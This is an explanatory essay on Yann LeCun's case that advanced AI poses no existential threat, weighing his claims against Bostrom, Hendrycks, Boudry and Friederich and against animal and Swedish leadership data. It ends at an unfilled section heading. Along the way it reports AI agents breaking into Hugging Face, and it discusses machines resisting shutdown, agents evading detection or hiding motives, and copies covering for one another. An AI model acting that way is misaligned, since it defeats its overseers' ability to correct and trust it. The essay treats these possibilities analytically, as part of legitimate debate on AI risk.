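# Yann LeCun's case that advanced AI poses no existential threat

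## What LeCun claims and what the dispute is about

Yann LeCun is a French computer scientist who helped to found deep learning, the neural-network technology behind the current AI boom. He holds that advanced AI, even AI far more intelligent than any person, poses no existential threat to humanity. An existential threat is a danger that could kill all humans or permanently end their control over their future, such as an asteroid as big as the one that killed the dinosaurs. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Forlini (2026), who interviewed him for Fortune, reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he is now the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about the risks of AI. Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. That figure circulates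 widely in American politics, and Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* repeated it in November 2026.

LeCun took his doctorate in Paris in 1987 and joined AT&T Bell Labs the following year. There he developed convolutional neural networks, which recognise images by running the same small pattern detectors over every part of a picture. Driver-assistance systems and medical image analysis now rely on them. He has taught at New York University since 2003. In 2013 he joined Facebook, now Meta, to create its AI research laboratory, and in 2018 he became the company's Chief AI Scientist. He described this career to a US Senate committee in the *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023). He has since left Meta. He remains a professor at New York University and is executive chairman of AMI Labs, according to the biographical note to LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation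 with the Google executive James Manyika. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, described AMI Labs as a Paris company that builds world models for industry. A world model learns to predict the next state of the world from the present state and an action. People have something similar in their heads, which is how they know, before they tip a full cup, that it will spill.

### The thesis

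At the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024), LeCun said there was "no question" that AI systems would at some point match and surpass human intellectual capabilities. He went a little further in a social media post covered in The Decoder's *Apex species humans remain in control as AI gets smarter*, where he expected them to be more intelligent "in all the domains that humans can handle (and more)".

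LeCun denies that superintelligent systems would endanger humanity. He told the Council that they "will do our bidding and remain under our control". He gave a rough date, "probably over the next decade or two", but the punctuation of the official record leaves it unclear whether he meant when such machines would arrive or how long they would obey us. The first reading makes better sense.

In the same speech, he said there was no evidence of any existential risk from current forms of AI. That claim is much weaker than his thesis about advanced AI, though the two are easy to confuse. A person could accept it for every system on sale in December 2024 and still fear what the laboratories would build next. The dispute is about the machines LeCun himself expects, which would surpass people and be able to plan and act in the physical world.

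LeCun has expressed this view with varying confidence. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador wrote in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American, that it was "unlikely" that people would unwittingly end up controlled by their machines. In the autumn of 2026 he told Forlini that he was not worried "at all". He also had "zero concerns" about recent incidents with AI agents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He blamed the incidents on bad system design and poor human oversight.

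LeCun accepts that someone could build a dangerous machine. He told TIME in January 2024 that there are "millions of ways" to build AI that would be bad, dangerous or useless, but that the question is whether there is a way to build it well. In a 2019 exchange with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Bengio and others, recorded in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he denied that there was a high risk of creating an existential threat by accident, writing that such threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". If someone did design one on purpose, he told TIME, smarter, well-behaved AI systems would take the bad ones down, much as police and armies do with people.

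LeCun claims that people will not lose control of superhuman machines by accident, and that if someone deliberately builds a hostile one, other machines will contain it.

### His quarrel with the word "general"

LeCun often says that he dislikes the term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, but he is objecting to the wording, not doubting how far machines can go. He told Manyika that people use AGI to mean human-level AI, and that the name wrongly implies that human intelligence is general. He thinks it is highly specialised, a set of abilities that evolution found useful for the survival of one species. If people had general intelligence, he argues, a 30-dollar gadget could not beat them at chess. He also cites the "no free lunch" theorems of machine learning, by which any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently, and concludes that a completely general intelligence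 cannot exist, in silicon or anywhere else.

LeCun prefers the term "advanced machine intelligence", or AMI, for the kind of intelligence that humans and other animals show, whether or not it reaches the human level. He accepts "artificial superintelligence" for machines beyond that level. At a Paris conference in February 2025, he said that his team pronounces AMI like *ami*, the French word for "friend" (transcribed on the blog Language Log under the title *AMI not AGI?*).

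LeCun's view that human minds are specialised does not lower his estimate of what machines will do. If anything, it supports a higher one, because a specialised mind does more things poorly, or not at all, than a general one would.

### The risks he accepts

LeCun accepts that AI can do harm. Zador and LeCun wrote that armed forces or others can, and almost certainly will, turn it into a weapon, and that this may lead to new modes of warfare. They expected AI to disrupt much of the economy, citing a forecast that it might in the long run displace 47 per cent of American jobs, and thought inequality might grow unless governments changed their fiscal policies. They also listed failures in applications on which lives depend, and the "unknown unknowns" of any new technology. The most extreme risk they listed was a third world war between armies of superintelligent robots still under human command.

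That last case marks a limit of the thesis, because such a war might kill everybody even if every machine obeyed its orders. LeCun argues at length about whether machines would turn on people, but he says much less about people using machines to attack each other.

LeCun also accepts that criminals could misuse AI, but he rates the risk lower than many do. In his Senate testimony he mentioned phishing scams and misinformation as things bad actors had already tried with earlier technologies. A year later he told the UN Security Council that predictions of a flood of AI-made disinformation had "clearly been overblown". He told TIME that a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had found that the AI systems of the time made it no easier to come up with a recipe for a biological weapon. "Future systems are a different story", he added, and he proposed weighing their risks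 against their benefits. He judged that open release would keep the "good guys" ahead.

LeCun seems to worry most about control of AI becoming concentrated. In October 2023 he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting "regulatory capture", or bending regulation to favour their own firms. If they succeeded, he wrote, the result would be a "catastrophe" in which "a small number of companies will control AI", as quoted in Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023). He argues that people will soon get nearly everything they read through AI assistants, so a society needs many different assistants for the same reason it needs many different newspapers. At the time he worked for Meta, which gave its Llama models away and stood to gain from rules that favoured open release. But he has held the same view since leaving.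 De Agostini's *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (2026) reports that regulatory capture still worries him more than extinction does.

### The terms of the argument

The dispute uses a few technical terms and is mostly about how a machine could come to act against people when nobody asked it to.

An objective is the quantity that a system's builders set it to maximize or minimize. For example, a car's navigation system has travel time as its objective and searches for the fastest route. Engineers call an objective a cost when smaller is better. An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about some outcome. A robot vacuum cleaner that finds its own way round the furniture is a simple agent, but a ceiling fan is not an agent because it doesn't choose what to do.

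An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues only because it helps to reach another goal. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that very different final goals lead capable agents to the same instrumental goals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. Similarly, a person saving for a wedding and a person who wants to open an animal shelter both want money.

The main argument for worry applies the thesis to machines. In the 2019 exchange, LeCun quoted the argument's best-known form, that a robot cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. Even a robot that does not fear death or want power would therefore have a reason to stop people from switching it off. In Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026), Hinton similarly argues that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will see that it needs to survive.

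The usual remedy is value alignment, which means making a system's objectives match what people want. Someone who sends a new assistant out for coffee "as fast as possible" does not want him to push to the front of the queue, and a sensible assistant would know that. But a machine whose only objective is speed would not take this into account unless its builders had found a way to include the other things people care about in its objective.

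A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. A phone keyboard does a simpler version of this when it suggests the next word. Today's chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Claude, do it well enough to write essays and computer programs.

### Six claims

LeCun has made his case in interviews, posts, speeches and short essays, but never as a single proof. His case can be divided into six claims.

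1. *Intelligence brings no drive to dominate.* A drive to dominate is a built-in motive, the wish for power over others for its own sake. Zador and LeCun argued that evolution gave some animals such a drive, and that intelligence no more produces it than horns do. AI systems never passed through natural selection, so they have no survival instinct unless somebody builds one in.

2. *The smartest rarely rule.* Even among humans, LeCun told TIME, the cleverest are not the chiefs, and he offered himself as one of many good problem-solvers with no wish to be anybody's boss. In the post reported by The Decoder he made the same point about companies, where the smartest employee does not automatically run the firm.

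3. *Harmful instrumental goals are easy to prevent.* Here LeCun grants that a badly chosen objective could lead a machine to resist or harm people. In the 2019 exchange he called such behaviour "easily avoidable by simple terms in the objective". Cars without brakes would kill people, he wrote, but nobody would be so stupid as to leave out the brakes.

4. *Engineers can make objective-driven systems safe by design.* Objective-driven AI is LeCun's name for systems that choose actions by searching for those whose predicted results best satisfy explicit objectives, with a world model supplying the predictions. Some of the objectives would be guardrails, safety conditions that every plan must satisfy. He told the UN Security Council that guardrails would shape the behaviour of machines much as inviolable laws would shape that of people.

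5. *Safety will come through gradual engineering.* Early jetliners lost wings and early cars had no seat belts, as LeCun reminded Russell and Bengio, and he expects mistakes with AI as well. He does not expect anyone to switch on a gigantic computer one day and lose the world to it the next minute. In Seoul in October 2026 he said that under proper safety standards developing AI is safer than building jets, and that because AI advances gradually in many fields no superhuman ruler can suddenly appear, according to Park (2026), in *Yann LeCun: "AI rule over humanity is science fiction"*, a Korean press report.

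6. *LLMs cannot reach human-level intelligence.* They are useful, LeCun told TIME, but they do not understand the physical world and cannot really reason or plan, and so they are not a path to the human level. He has held to this through some striking results. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the great unsolved problems of mathematics, which he said he had found with the help of Claude, and Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that there was still no car able to drive itself everywhere, a skill most 17-year-olds pick up in 20 hours of practice, as quoted in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026).

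Claims 1 and 2 are about the motives a very intelligent machine would have. Claims 3, 4 and 5 are about engineering. In these, LeCun supposes that something could go wrong with a machine's goals and argues that competent builders will prevent it or fix it. Claim 6 is about timing, or how far the systems now in use are from the ones people fear. LeCun means the other five claims to hold even when machines have become more intelligent than their owners.

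There is some overlap. Claim 5 is partly about timing, because it requires progress to be slow enough for engineers to learn from their failures. Claim 3 belongs partly with the motives, because a machine that protects itself so that it can fetch the coffee behaves, until it finishes the errand, much like one with a drive to survive.

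## The argument that intelligence brings no drive to dominate

LeCun made his first claim most fully in an essay he wrote with Zador for *Scientific American* in September 2019. They began with two film computers: HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which turns on its crew to save itself, and Skynet in *The Terminator*, which becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war. Both stories rest on the assumption that a sufficiently intelligent machine will do whatever it must to survive, probably including ruling over people. Zador and LeCun traced this assumption to our primate ancestors, among whom intelligence helped individuals rise in the group and have offspring. As a result, they argued, people tend to treat intelligence and the wish to dominate as one thing.

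### The steps of the argument

Their reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion.

1. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. It supplies the means, not the goal.
2. The survival instinct, and the urge to dominate that grows out of it, came from natural selection.
3. AI systems did not pass through natural selection.
4. Therefore AI systems will have neither a survival instinct nor an urge to dominate, unless people put them in.

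Zador and LeCun wrote that AI systems "did not need to evolve a survival instinct", which is true, but a creature can have a trait it never needed to evolve. Parrots, for example, did not evolve to swear, but they can learn to from people. The conclusion follows only if natural selection and deliberate design are the only ways a machine can acquire such a motive, and the essay does not argue for that.

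### The evidence from animals

Zador and LeCun questioned the link between intelligence and dominance by asking what we would believe if we had evolved from elephants or orangutans, which are among the most intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants, they wrote, live in tightly cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy or matriarch, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Orangutans live largely alone. The females do not seek dominance, and the males "occasionally fight" over them. Zador and LeCun concluded that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence, and added that among humans, too, those who seek power are rarely the smartest.

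Research on elephants supports part of this. *Males have more aggressive and less sociable personalities than females*, a study of semi-captive Asian elephants, supports the contrast between the sexes. *Strategies of protected area use by Asian elephants* reports that groups in one wild population split and re-form so often that females find it hard to enforce a rank order. The claim about matriarchs is more doubtful. According to *Social Interactions in Two Groups of Zoo-Housed Adult Female Asian Elephants*, wild Asian herds, like African ones, follow a matriarch, usually the oldest female. But she is more like an experienced guide than a tyrant, because the herd relies on what she knows.

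Female elephants are not peaceful everywhere, either. *Do food distribution and competitor density affect agonistic behaviour* (Gautam and Vidya, 2023) reports full-day observations in the Kabini grassland of southern India, where females of the same clan clashed often and females of different clans clashed even more. An earlier study followed three clans in a neighbouring forest for three years and recorded only one clash between clans. Gautam and Vidya attributed the difference mainly to the grassland having much more food than the forest, and thought crowding might also play a part.

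Male orangutans compete for dominance more than "occasionally". Some adult males have large cheek pads, called flanges, and a loud call that carries for more than a kilometre, while others go without them for ten years or more after reaching sexual maturity. At Tuanan, on Borneo, van Noordwijk, LaBarge and colleagues (2023), in *Reproductive success of Bornean orangutan males*, found that flanged males could always displace unflanged ones, but that rank among the flanged males kept changing. In 15 years the researchers saw only 132 hostile encounters in which they could identify both males, but the wounds found on males suggest that fights are common. At Gunung Palung, also on Borneo, 81 per cent of the males that researchers had followed for at least five days had wounds from other orangutans, according to *Possible Male Infanticide in Wild Orangutans and a Re-evaluation of Infanticide Risk*.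 Many males have bent or missing fingers from bites. Rank is more stable on Sumatra, and *Variation in developmental arrest among male orangutans* describes a local dominant male there who has a near monopoly on mating with fertile females.

Evidence from other primates weakens the remark about testosterone. *Risk-taking incentives predict aggression heuristics in female gorillas* found that female gorillas form very stable hierarchies and direct most of their aggression at females below them. *Victims of Infanticide and Conspecific Bite Wounding in a Female-Dominant Primate* concerns a lemur species whose females are markedly aggressive and dominate the males. Females also produce testosterone, so these cases do not rule out a link with the hormone, but they show that a sex difference in two species is weak evidence for such a link.

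Zador and LeCun don't need the point about testosterone. They need only show that high intelligence can exist without a strong urge to dominate, and orangutans are a good enough example, because nobody supposes that the females are much less intelligent than the scarred males. However, the behavior of the same animals suggests that fighting for dominance appears wherever competition rewards it, whether with a mate or a patch of good grass, and this matters for machines that compete. Since all these animals evolved, we can't learn from them what a mind with no evolutionary history would want.

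### What LeCun shares with Nick Bostrom

Many people who fear advanced AI accept that intelligence does not supply goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis and built his case for concern partly on it. Intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal" in the sense that they can be drawn as perpendicular axes of a graph, where nearly every point represents a possible agent.

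Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. A machine could be extremely intelligent in this sense and have no goal except counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows a few exceptions at the extremes. For example, a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

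Like Zador and LeCun, Bostrom warns against reading human motives into machines. He borrows an illustration from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the danger of AI. Old science-fiction magazines sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress, as if a giant insect would find her attractive. Bostrom thinks an AI's motives could be even less human than an alien's, because the alien would at least have evolved. Yudkowsky also holds the orthogonality thesis. *Orthogonality thesis*, Pablo's reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists a 2013 essay by Yudkowsky next to Bostrom's paper as further reading.

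Some philosophers would reject this common ground. *The domain of orthogonality* argues that if moral truths motivate anyone who understands them, a sufficiently intelligent mind could not have monstrous goals, and a large part of Bostrom's graph is empty. Bostrom replies that a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral truths.

Bostrom and LeCun draw opposite lessons from the orthogonality thesis. LeCun stresses that intelligence brings no malice, but by the same reasoning it brings no kindness. Zador and LeCun wrote that machine intelligence can "serve whatever goals we set for it". The thesis supports the claim that a machine could serve any goal, but not the claim that we would be the ones to set it. Bostrom points out that even if a superintelligent machine with humane goals is possible, it might be very hard to build.

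Bostrom then adds the thesis of instrumental convergence, which explains why the coffee-fetching robot would protect itself without any wish to survive. He prefers not to call such self-protection a drive. He notes that people have no drive to fill in a tax return, but they do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with other things they want.

Zador and LeCun therefore have a good answer to the fear of a machine like Skynet that seeks power for its own sake, but they have not answered the fear of one that seeks power to achieve a harmless goal. LeCun addresses that possibility separately, arguing that engineers can easily prevent it.

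### Whether competition could breed selfish machines

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, argues that AI is subject to natural selection. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) starts from three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ from one another, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that things without genes can meet these conditions, and gives web browsers as an example. Users abandoned Internet Explorer, and Microsoft replaced it with a browser built on the same technology as Google's Chrome. He argues that AI agents also meet the conditions, because companies adapt agents to different jobs, base new versions on old ones and copy whatever works.

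Hendrycks describes how selfish behaviour could spread without anyone wanting it. Suppose that one company tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent may seldom break the law, but it will occasionally make a profit that the first has to pass up, and rivals will copy it. Or suppose that a company can easily switch off one agent, while another is so involved in daily business that switching it off would be a nuisance. The second is more likely to still be running a year later. Selfish behaviour can spread this way without malice, just as it does among male lions, which leave more cubs of their own when they kill those of other males.

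If Hendrycks is right, a machine could become selfish without being designed to. But he uses "selfish" broadly, for any behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others. He counts an AI that takes over somebody's job as selfish, even if it has no idea what a human is. He also grants that such selfishness need not involve power-seeking or self-preservation. His conclusion therefore does not establish a drive to dominate, though machines that spread in this way could do great harm without one.

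The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich answered Hendrycks in their paper *The Selfish Machine?*, which uses Zador and LeCun's essay as its example of the optimists' case. They accept that the development of AI meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Dogs differ, puppies take after their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because breeders get rid of the dogs that bite. They accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. The broad meaning includes breeding, but only blind selection, in which nobody chooses, tends to make creatures selfish.

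For Boudry and Friederich, the deciding factor is who controls reproduction. People decide which AI systems to build, copy and release, and GPT-5 did not evolve from GPT-4 through a struggle between models in the wild. Competition between companies does not change this by itself. Airlines compete hard, and flying has become much safer, because passengers and regulators punish airlines that crash. But Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since an army could select AI systems for how well they kill, just as some breeders select dogs for viciousness.

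Hendrycks had anticipated the comparison with breeding. He argues that AI companies are not free to select whatever traits they like. A company that weeds out selfish traits may lose to one that does not, and by the time anyone notices a fault, customers may depend too heavily on the system to give it up.

Boudry and Friederich are right that competition alone is not enough to make machines selfish, and that the outcome depends on what buyers, companies and regulators reward. The weak point in their comparison is that breeders can select only against faults they can see. A breeder can see that a dog bites, but people train AI systems by rewarding answers that they *think* are true, so a system can succeed by seeming useful. Boudry and Friederich grant that a selfish system which understood its situation might hide its motives to survive the selection, but they object that this assumes the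 very selfishness Hendrycks set out to explain. That is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but it fails if the selfishness could have another source.

Boudry and Friederich also concede that if AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision and compete for money and computing power, they would "go feral", like farm animals that escape and breed in the wild, and Hendrycks's fears would be justified. In *The Selfish Machine*, a plain-language version of the paper, Boudry (2025) says that Friederich now worries less that evolution will produce selfish machines, though he still fears other disasters, while Boudry himself takes the evolutionary danger more seriously than he used to. The absence of natural selection, which Zador and LeCun treat as inherent to AI, depends on how people currently manage it, and they could stop managing it that way.

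### Whether machines could learn human motives from human writing

Domesticated animals keep some of their wild ancestors' instincts. Boudry notes that dogs still bite and that cattle still kick when somebody tries to slaughter them. AI systems have no such ancestors, but large language models learn from the writing of people, who did evolve and who write a great deal about clinging to life, envying their rivals and scheming for power. To continue a play about a man who murders his way to the throne, a model has to capture something of how such a man thinks. Natural selection might therefore shape AI indirectly, through human writing.

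Bostrom described a similar possibility in 2012. A detailed copy of a human brain, run on a computer, might inherit the person's motives and keep some of them even after engineers had made it superintelligent. He urged caution about this inference because the copying could corrupt those motives. A library is a much looser template than a brain, so his example supports the objection only modestly.

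The natural reply is that a system can imitate a motive without having it, as novelists do when they write convincing murderers. Human writing is also full of kindness, and companies train their models further to bring that out. Boudry mentions chatbots that encouraged suicide or tried to entice journalists to leave their spouses, and says that companies hurry to stamp out such behaviour. That is some comfort, but the behaviour presumably appeared without anyone at those companies intending it.

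If a system can act, it may not matter much whether its motive is real. An agent that plays a power-hungry character while controlling a bank account can do the same damage as one that wants power. Imitation could also combine with the selection that Hendrycks describes. He expects people to be more likely to keep an AI that pleads "please don't turn me off!", whether or not it feels anything, and the human writing used to train a model contains thousands of such pleas that it could imitate.

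LeCun can answer this objection because he expects advanced machines to be objective-driven systems, not language models. But then his claim that AI will have no drive to dominate depends on his claim that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence. If they do reach it, he will need another reason to think they have not picked up the motives of the people who wrote their training text.

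## The claim that the smartest people rarely rule

LeCun's second claim is that the smartest people rarely rule. He used it in his "apex species" post to argue that humans would stay on top even after machines became more intelligent, because the species on top is the one that sets the agenda, whether or not it is the smartest. He wrote that the drive to dominate has "absolutely nothing to do with intelligence", as quoted by The Decoder. In an October 2023 Financial Times interview, reported by Business Insider, he said that if the smartest humans wanted to dominate others, Albert Einstein and other scientists would have been "both rich and powerful, and they were ...".

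### Wanting power and winning it

These remarks combine the claim that clever people do not especially want power with the claim that cleverness does not win power for those who want it. Applied to machines, the first suggests that a superhuman AI would not try to take over, and the second suggests that it might fail if it tried.

The Einstein example sets the two claims against each other. LeCun infers that Einstein did not want power from the fact that he did not have it. But this works only if someone as clever as Einstein could have had power by wanting it, in which case cleverness does win power. If it doesn't, Einstein may have longed to rule the world and simply been bad at it. (He turned down the largely ceremonial presidency of Israel in 1952, so LeCun is probably right about his wishes.)

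When LeCun made the same point to TIME, his interviewer, Billy Perrigo, replied that the people with the urge to dominate are the ones who end up in power. LeCun answered that this urge "is not correlated with intelligence at all". Both could be right. If the urge is unrelated to intelligence, it is as common among very clever people as among everyone else, and one clever person who has it can be enough to cause a country problems. Similarly, a thousand AI systems without the urge would not make one that has it harmless unless they could stop it.

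### What Swedish test scores show

Sweden has good data on whether clever people get power, because for decades its army tested the reasoning of nearly every young man, usually at 18. In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) linked the scores of men born between 1951 and 1980 to records of six elections from 1991 to 2010. The scores run from 1 to 9, and only the top 4 per cent of men get a 9. The average man scored 5.1. Men who stood for a municipal council and lost averaged 5.6, elected councillors 6.0, mayors 6.4 and members of parliament 6.7. Members of parliament were therefore about 0.84 standard deviations above the average man, or roughly 13 points on an IQ scale, and mayors about 0.68, or 10 points.

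The men took the test before their careers began, so holding office cannot have raised their scores. Family background explains only a small part of the difference. Elected politicians also outscored their own brothers, by a margin 70 per cent as large as their lead over the population.

However, politicians were not the highest scorers. Dal Bó and colleagues compared them with other professions in 2011, using the reasoning score and a leadership score. Army psychologists gave the leadership score after an interview about qualities such as maturity, persistence and calm under stress.

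| Group | Reasoning score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |

Academic economists fit LeCun's description well, since they reason better than all the politicians but score lower on leadership than mayors and members of parliament. Doctors fit less well, because they score about as high on leadership as members of parliament. Swedes also commonly see a mayor as more influential than an ordinary member of parliament, though mayors score slightly lower.

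The pattern in business is similar. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2017), in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, used the same army tests to study 1.3 million men, about 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The median chief executive of a large company (assets above $1.3 billion) scored higher than 83 per cent of men on reasoning and 92 per cent on the psychologists' assessment of character, and was taller than 74 per cent. Character had nearly twice the weight of reasoning in predicting who would become a chief executive, and a centimetre of height had about the same weight as one IQ point.

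Only 17 per cent of these large-company chiefs were in the top 4 per cent for reasoning. That supports LeCun's remark that the smartest are not usually the chiefs, but it also means top scorers were about four times as common among the chiefs as among men in general. Similarly, height helps in basketball even though most professional players are not among the tallest few hundred people in their country.

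According to Science Norway, Knüpfer and his colleagues suspect that many of the smartest people think the pay for the top job isn't worth the pressure and uncertainty. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because about 18,000 men in their data had a better combination of reasoning, character and height than the median large-company chief and had gone into management, where the top job is the natural end of the career. They outnumbered the large-company chiefs by more than a hundred to one, so most of them presumably missed out because there were too few large companies to run.

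So cleverness helps people win power, but less than character does, and it is far from enough on its own. The scores are weaker evidence about who wants power, because the army did not measure the wish to dominate. They also cover only men, in a stable democracy where nobody takes office by force. And the scale stops at 9, so an able engineer and Einstein could both get the top score.

### Whether a leader can be too clever

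Another study supports LeCun more directly. In *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2017), Antonakis, House and Simonton tested a theory that Simonton had proposed in 1985. He argued that a leader should be clever enough that few members of the group can outsmart him, but not so clever that most of them cannot understand him. The theory puts the best level of intelligence at about 1.2 standard deviations above the group's average, which meant an IQ of about 124 for the managers in the study.

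The researchers collected ratings of 379 middle managers, mostly in multinational companies, from an average of seven or eight colleagues each. They also had the results of a 12-minute intelligence test for 171 of the managers. Ratings of good leadership rose with the manager's IQ up to about 120, levelled off, and were clearly falling by 128. This pattern appeared in eight of the ten kinds of good leadership they measured. The researchers also expected bad leadership, such as failing to act until something goes wrong, to be least common near the same IQ, but they did not find this.

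The sample is small, and because the managers' average IQ was about 111, few can have scored far above 128. The colleagues were also rating how the managers behaved, not how their departments performed. Antonakis told his university, the University of Lausanne, that a very high IQ should be less of a problem in a strategic post, where people judge a leader mainly by results. The paper mentions a similar split among American presidents, the brightest of whom tended to perform better in office but to win election by the narrowest margins.

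A machine probably wouldn't have the same handicap. Simonton's theory assumes that clever leaders do not simplify what they say, because simplifying might sound condescending to some listeners and unsophisticated to others. Antonakis and colleagues note that if leaders could simplify their message and still have everyone accept it, extra intelligence would always help, though by less and less. Chatbots can already do something like this, such as explaining inflation to a seven-year-old and then to a central banker.

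### The gorilla problem

All these studies compare people with other people, whose minds differ much less than those of different species. The smartest and least smart members of the Swedish parliament can both read, drive a car and plan a holiday. LeCun expects machines to surpass people in every domain, and comparisons within one species may be weak evidence about a gap that large.

Many critics therefore prefer to compare humans with gorillas. A gorilla is much stronger than a person, but whether gorillas survive now depends on what people do with the forests. Stuart Russell uses the term "gorilla problem" for the prospect of humans ending up in the same position relative to machines. People came to control the fate of gorillas because they wanted the farmland, timber and minerals where gorillas lived, not because they wished to dominate them. Similarly, a person and a machine with conflicting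 goals could end up in a struggle even if neither had any desire for power.

According to The Decoder, LeCun argues that AI is not designed to compete with humans for the same resources, and that it will live in symbiosis with people because people will set its goals. Engineers do have a great deal of influence over a machine's goals, while gorillas had none over humans' goals. This difference is real, but it has nothing to do with whether the smartest people rule. LeCun's answer depends on engineers being able to give the machine the goals they intend, and if they get the goals wrong, the comparison with gorillas applies again.

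A different reply is that people gained power over gorillas collectively, not through superior individual brains. An unarmed person cannot defeat an angry silverback by intelligence alone. Humans 100,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours, but they had no chainsaws, mines or nature reserves. Those came mainly because people passed on what they had learned and worked together in ever larger groups. On this view, a single brilliant machine might be no more dangerous than a single brilliant person, who needs other people's tools and help to get much done.

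Humans do need large brains to take part in culture at all. But if human power comes mostly from culture and cooperation, machines could be better than people at sharing knowledge. An AI system trained on human writing begins with much of what people have passed on. It is also easier to copy than human expertise. A hospital needs many years to train another surgeon, but as soon as a company has the computers, it can start another thousand copies of a program, each with all the knowledge of the first.

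This has limits. Copies of one system share its blind spots, so a thousand of them may all make the same mistake. They also will not always cooperate. Two copies of a chess program, each with the objective of winning the same tournament, are opponents. And for now, machines depend on people to run power stations and make chips. Even so, the argument from culture weakens LeCun's case more than it helps. It makes a single brilliant AI working in isolation less frightening, but he expects AI systems to be numerous, used everywhere, and more capable than people.

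### Bosses and their cleverer assistants

LeCun often compares people's future with AI to a boss's relationship with a clever staff. In a post quoted by Futurism, he wrote that political, business and military leaders have advisers who are often smarter than they are, and asked why anyone would feel threatened by leading machines that are smarter. He made the comparison again in 2026, telling Manyika that scientists will direct AI systems as a professor directs a PhD student, and that even if the systems are better at solving problems, "we will still be their boss". He noted that a PhD student, unlike an AI system, is supposed to become independent in the end.

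LeCun is right that less able people often manage more able ones without trouble. A finance director may be much cleverer than the head of her company and could empty its accounts within days, but bosses have a lot of help in staying in charge.

An employee who is smarter than her boss still needs the salary he controls. An AI system has no living expenses, so wages will not keep it loyal. It does need electricity and computers, which people can cut off, but doing so is more like firing an employee than paying one.

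Switching off an AI system seems to be an easy equivalent of dismissing an employee, but a company that has handed most of its work to one system may find that it can't do so without closing the business. The threat of being switched off also won't deter a system that doesn't mind it, and it gives a system that does mind a reason to stop its owners from carrying it out.

The law also helps keep people in check. If the finance director steals the money, the police have one person to look for, and she risks prison. A court cannot imprison a program, and there may be another copy of it in a different country. The law can still punish the companies that make and use AI, which gives them a reason to be careful. But it acts mostly after the damage, and only works if the courts and the police are still able to act.

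Finally, the director has colleagues who check her figures, and some of them would like her job, which gives them a reason to look for mistakes. This safeguard could carry over to AI better than the others. A company could have AI systems from several makers check one another's work at all hours. The checks would be weaker if all the systems were copies of the same one, because copies could share the same faults or cover for one another.

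The director also has only a modest advantage over her boss. She gets tired, can be in only one meeting at a time and could not run the company without the rest of the staff. The machines LeCun envisions would have fewer of these limits, so the safeguards would have to work against something much more capable than she is.

Even human bosses sometimes lose power to their subordinates. The early Frankish kings left the running of their kingdom to the heads of their household staff, and in 751 one of these, Pepin the Short, sent the king to a monastery and took the throne. LeCun could reply that Pepin had a drive to dominate and that machines will not. In the post quoted by Futurism, he wrote that AI assistants "will simply have hardwired drives to submit and not dominate". If engineers can build such drives, people will stay in charge whether or not clever humans usually rule. If they can't,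 the example of human bosses is much less reassuring, because most of what protects those bosses would work less well on machines.

The Frankish kings had also lost most of their power long before 751, by letting their staff make the decisions. Something similar could happen with AI even if no machine wanted power. A manager who finds that her assistant's advice is nearly always right will start to approve it without reading it, and eventually the assistant will be making the decisions. LeCun's own advice on running a laboratory tends toward this kind of delegation. He told Manyika that managers who want breakthroughs should give people "a very long leash" and get out of their way. Manyika asked whether people should therefore "hire" the best AI systems, once they are capable enough, and get out of their way too. LeCun replied that this would make sense only if researchers had already found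 all the main ideas in AI, which he does not believe. He did not say whether it would be safe once they had found them.

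## The 2019 exchange with Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio

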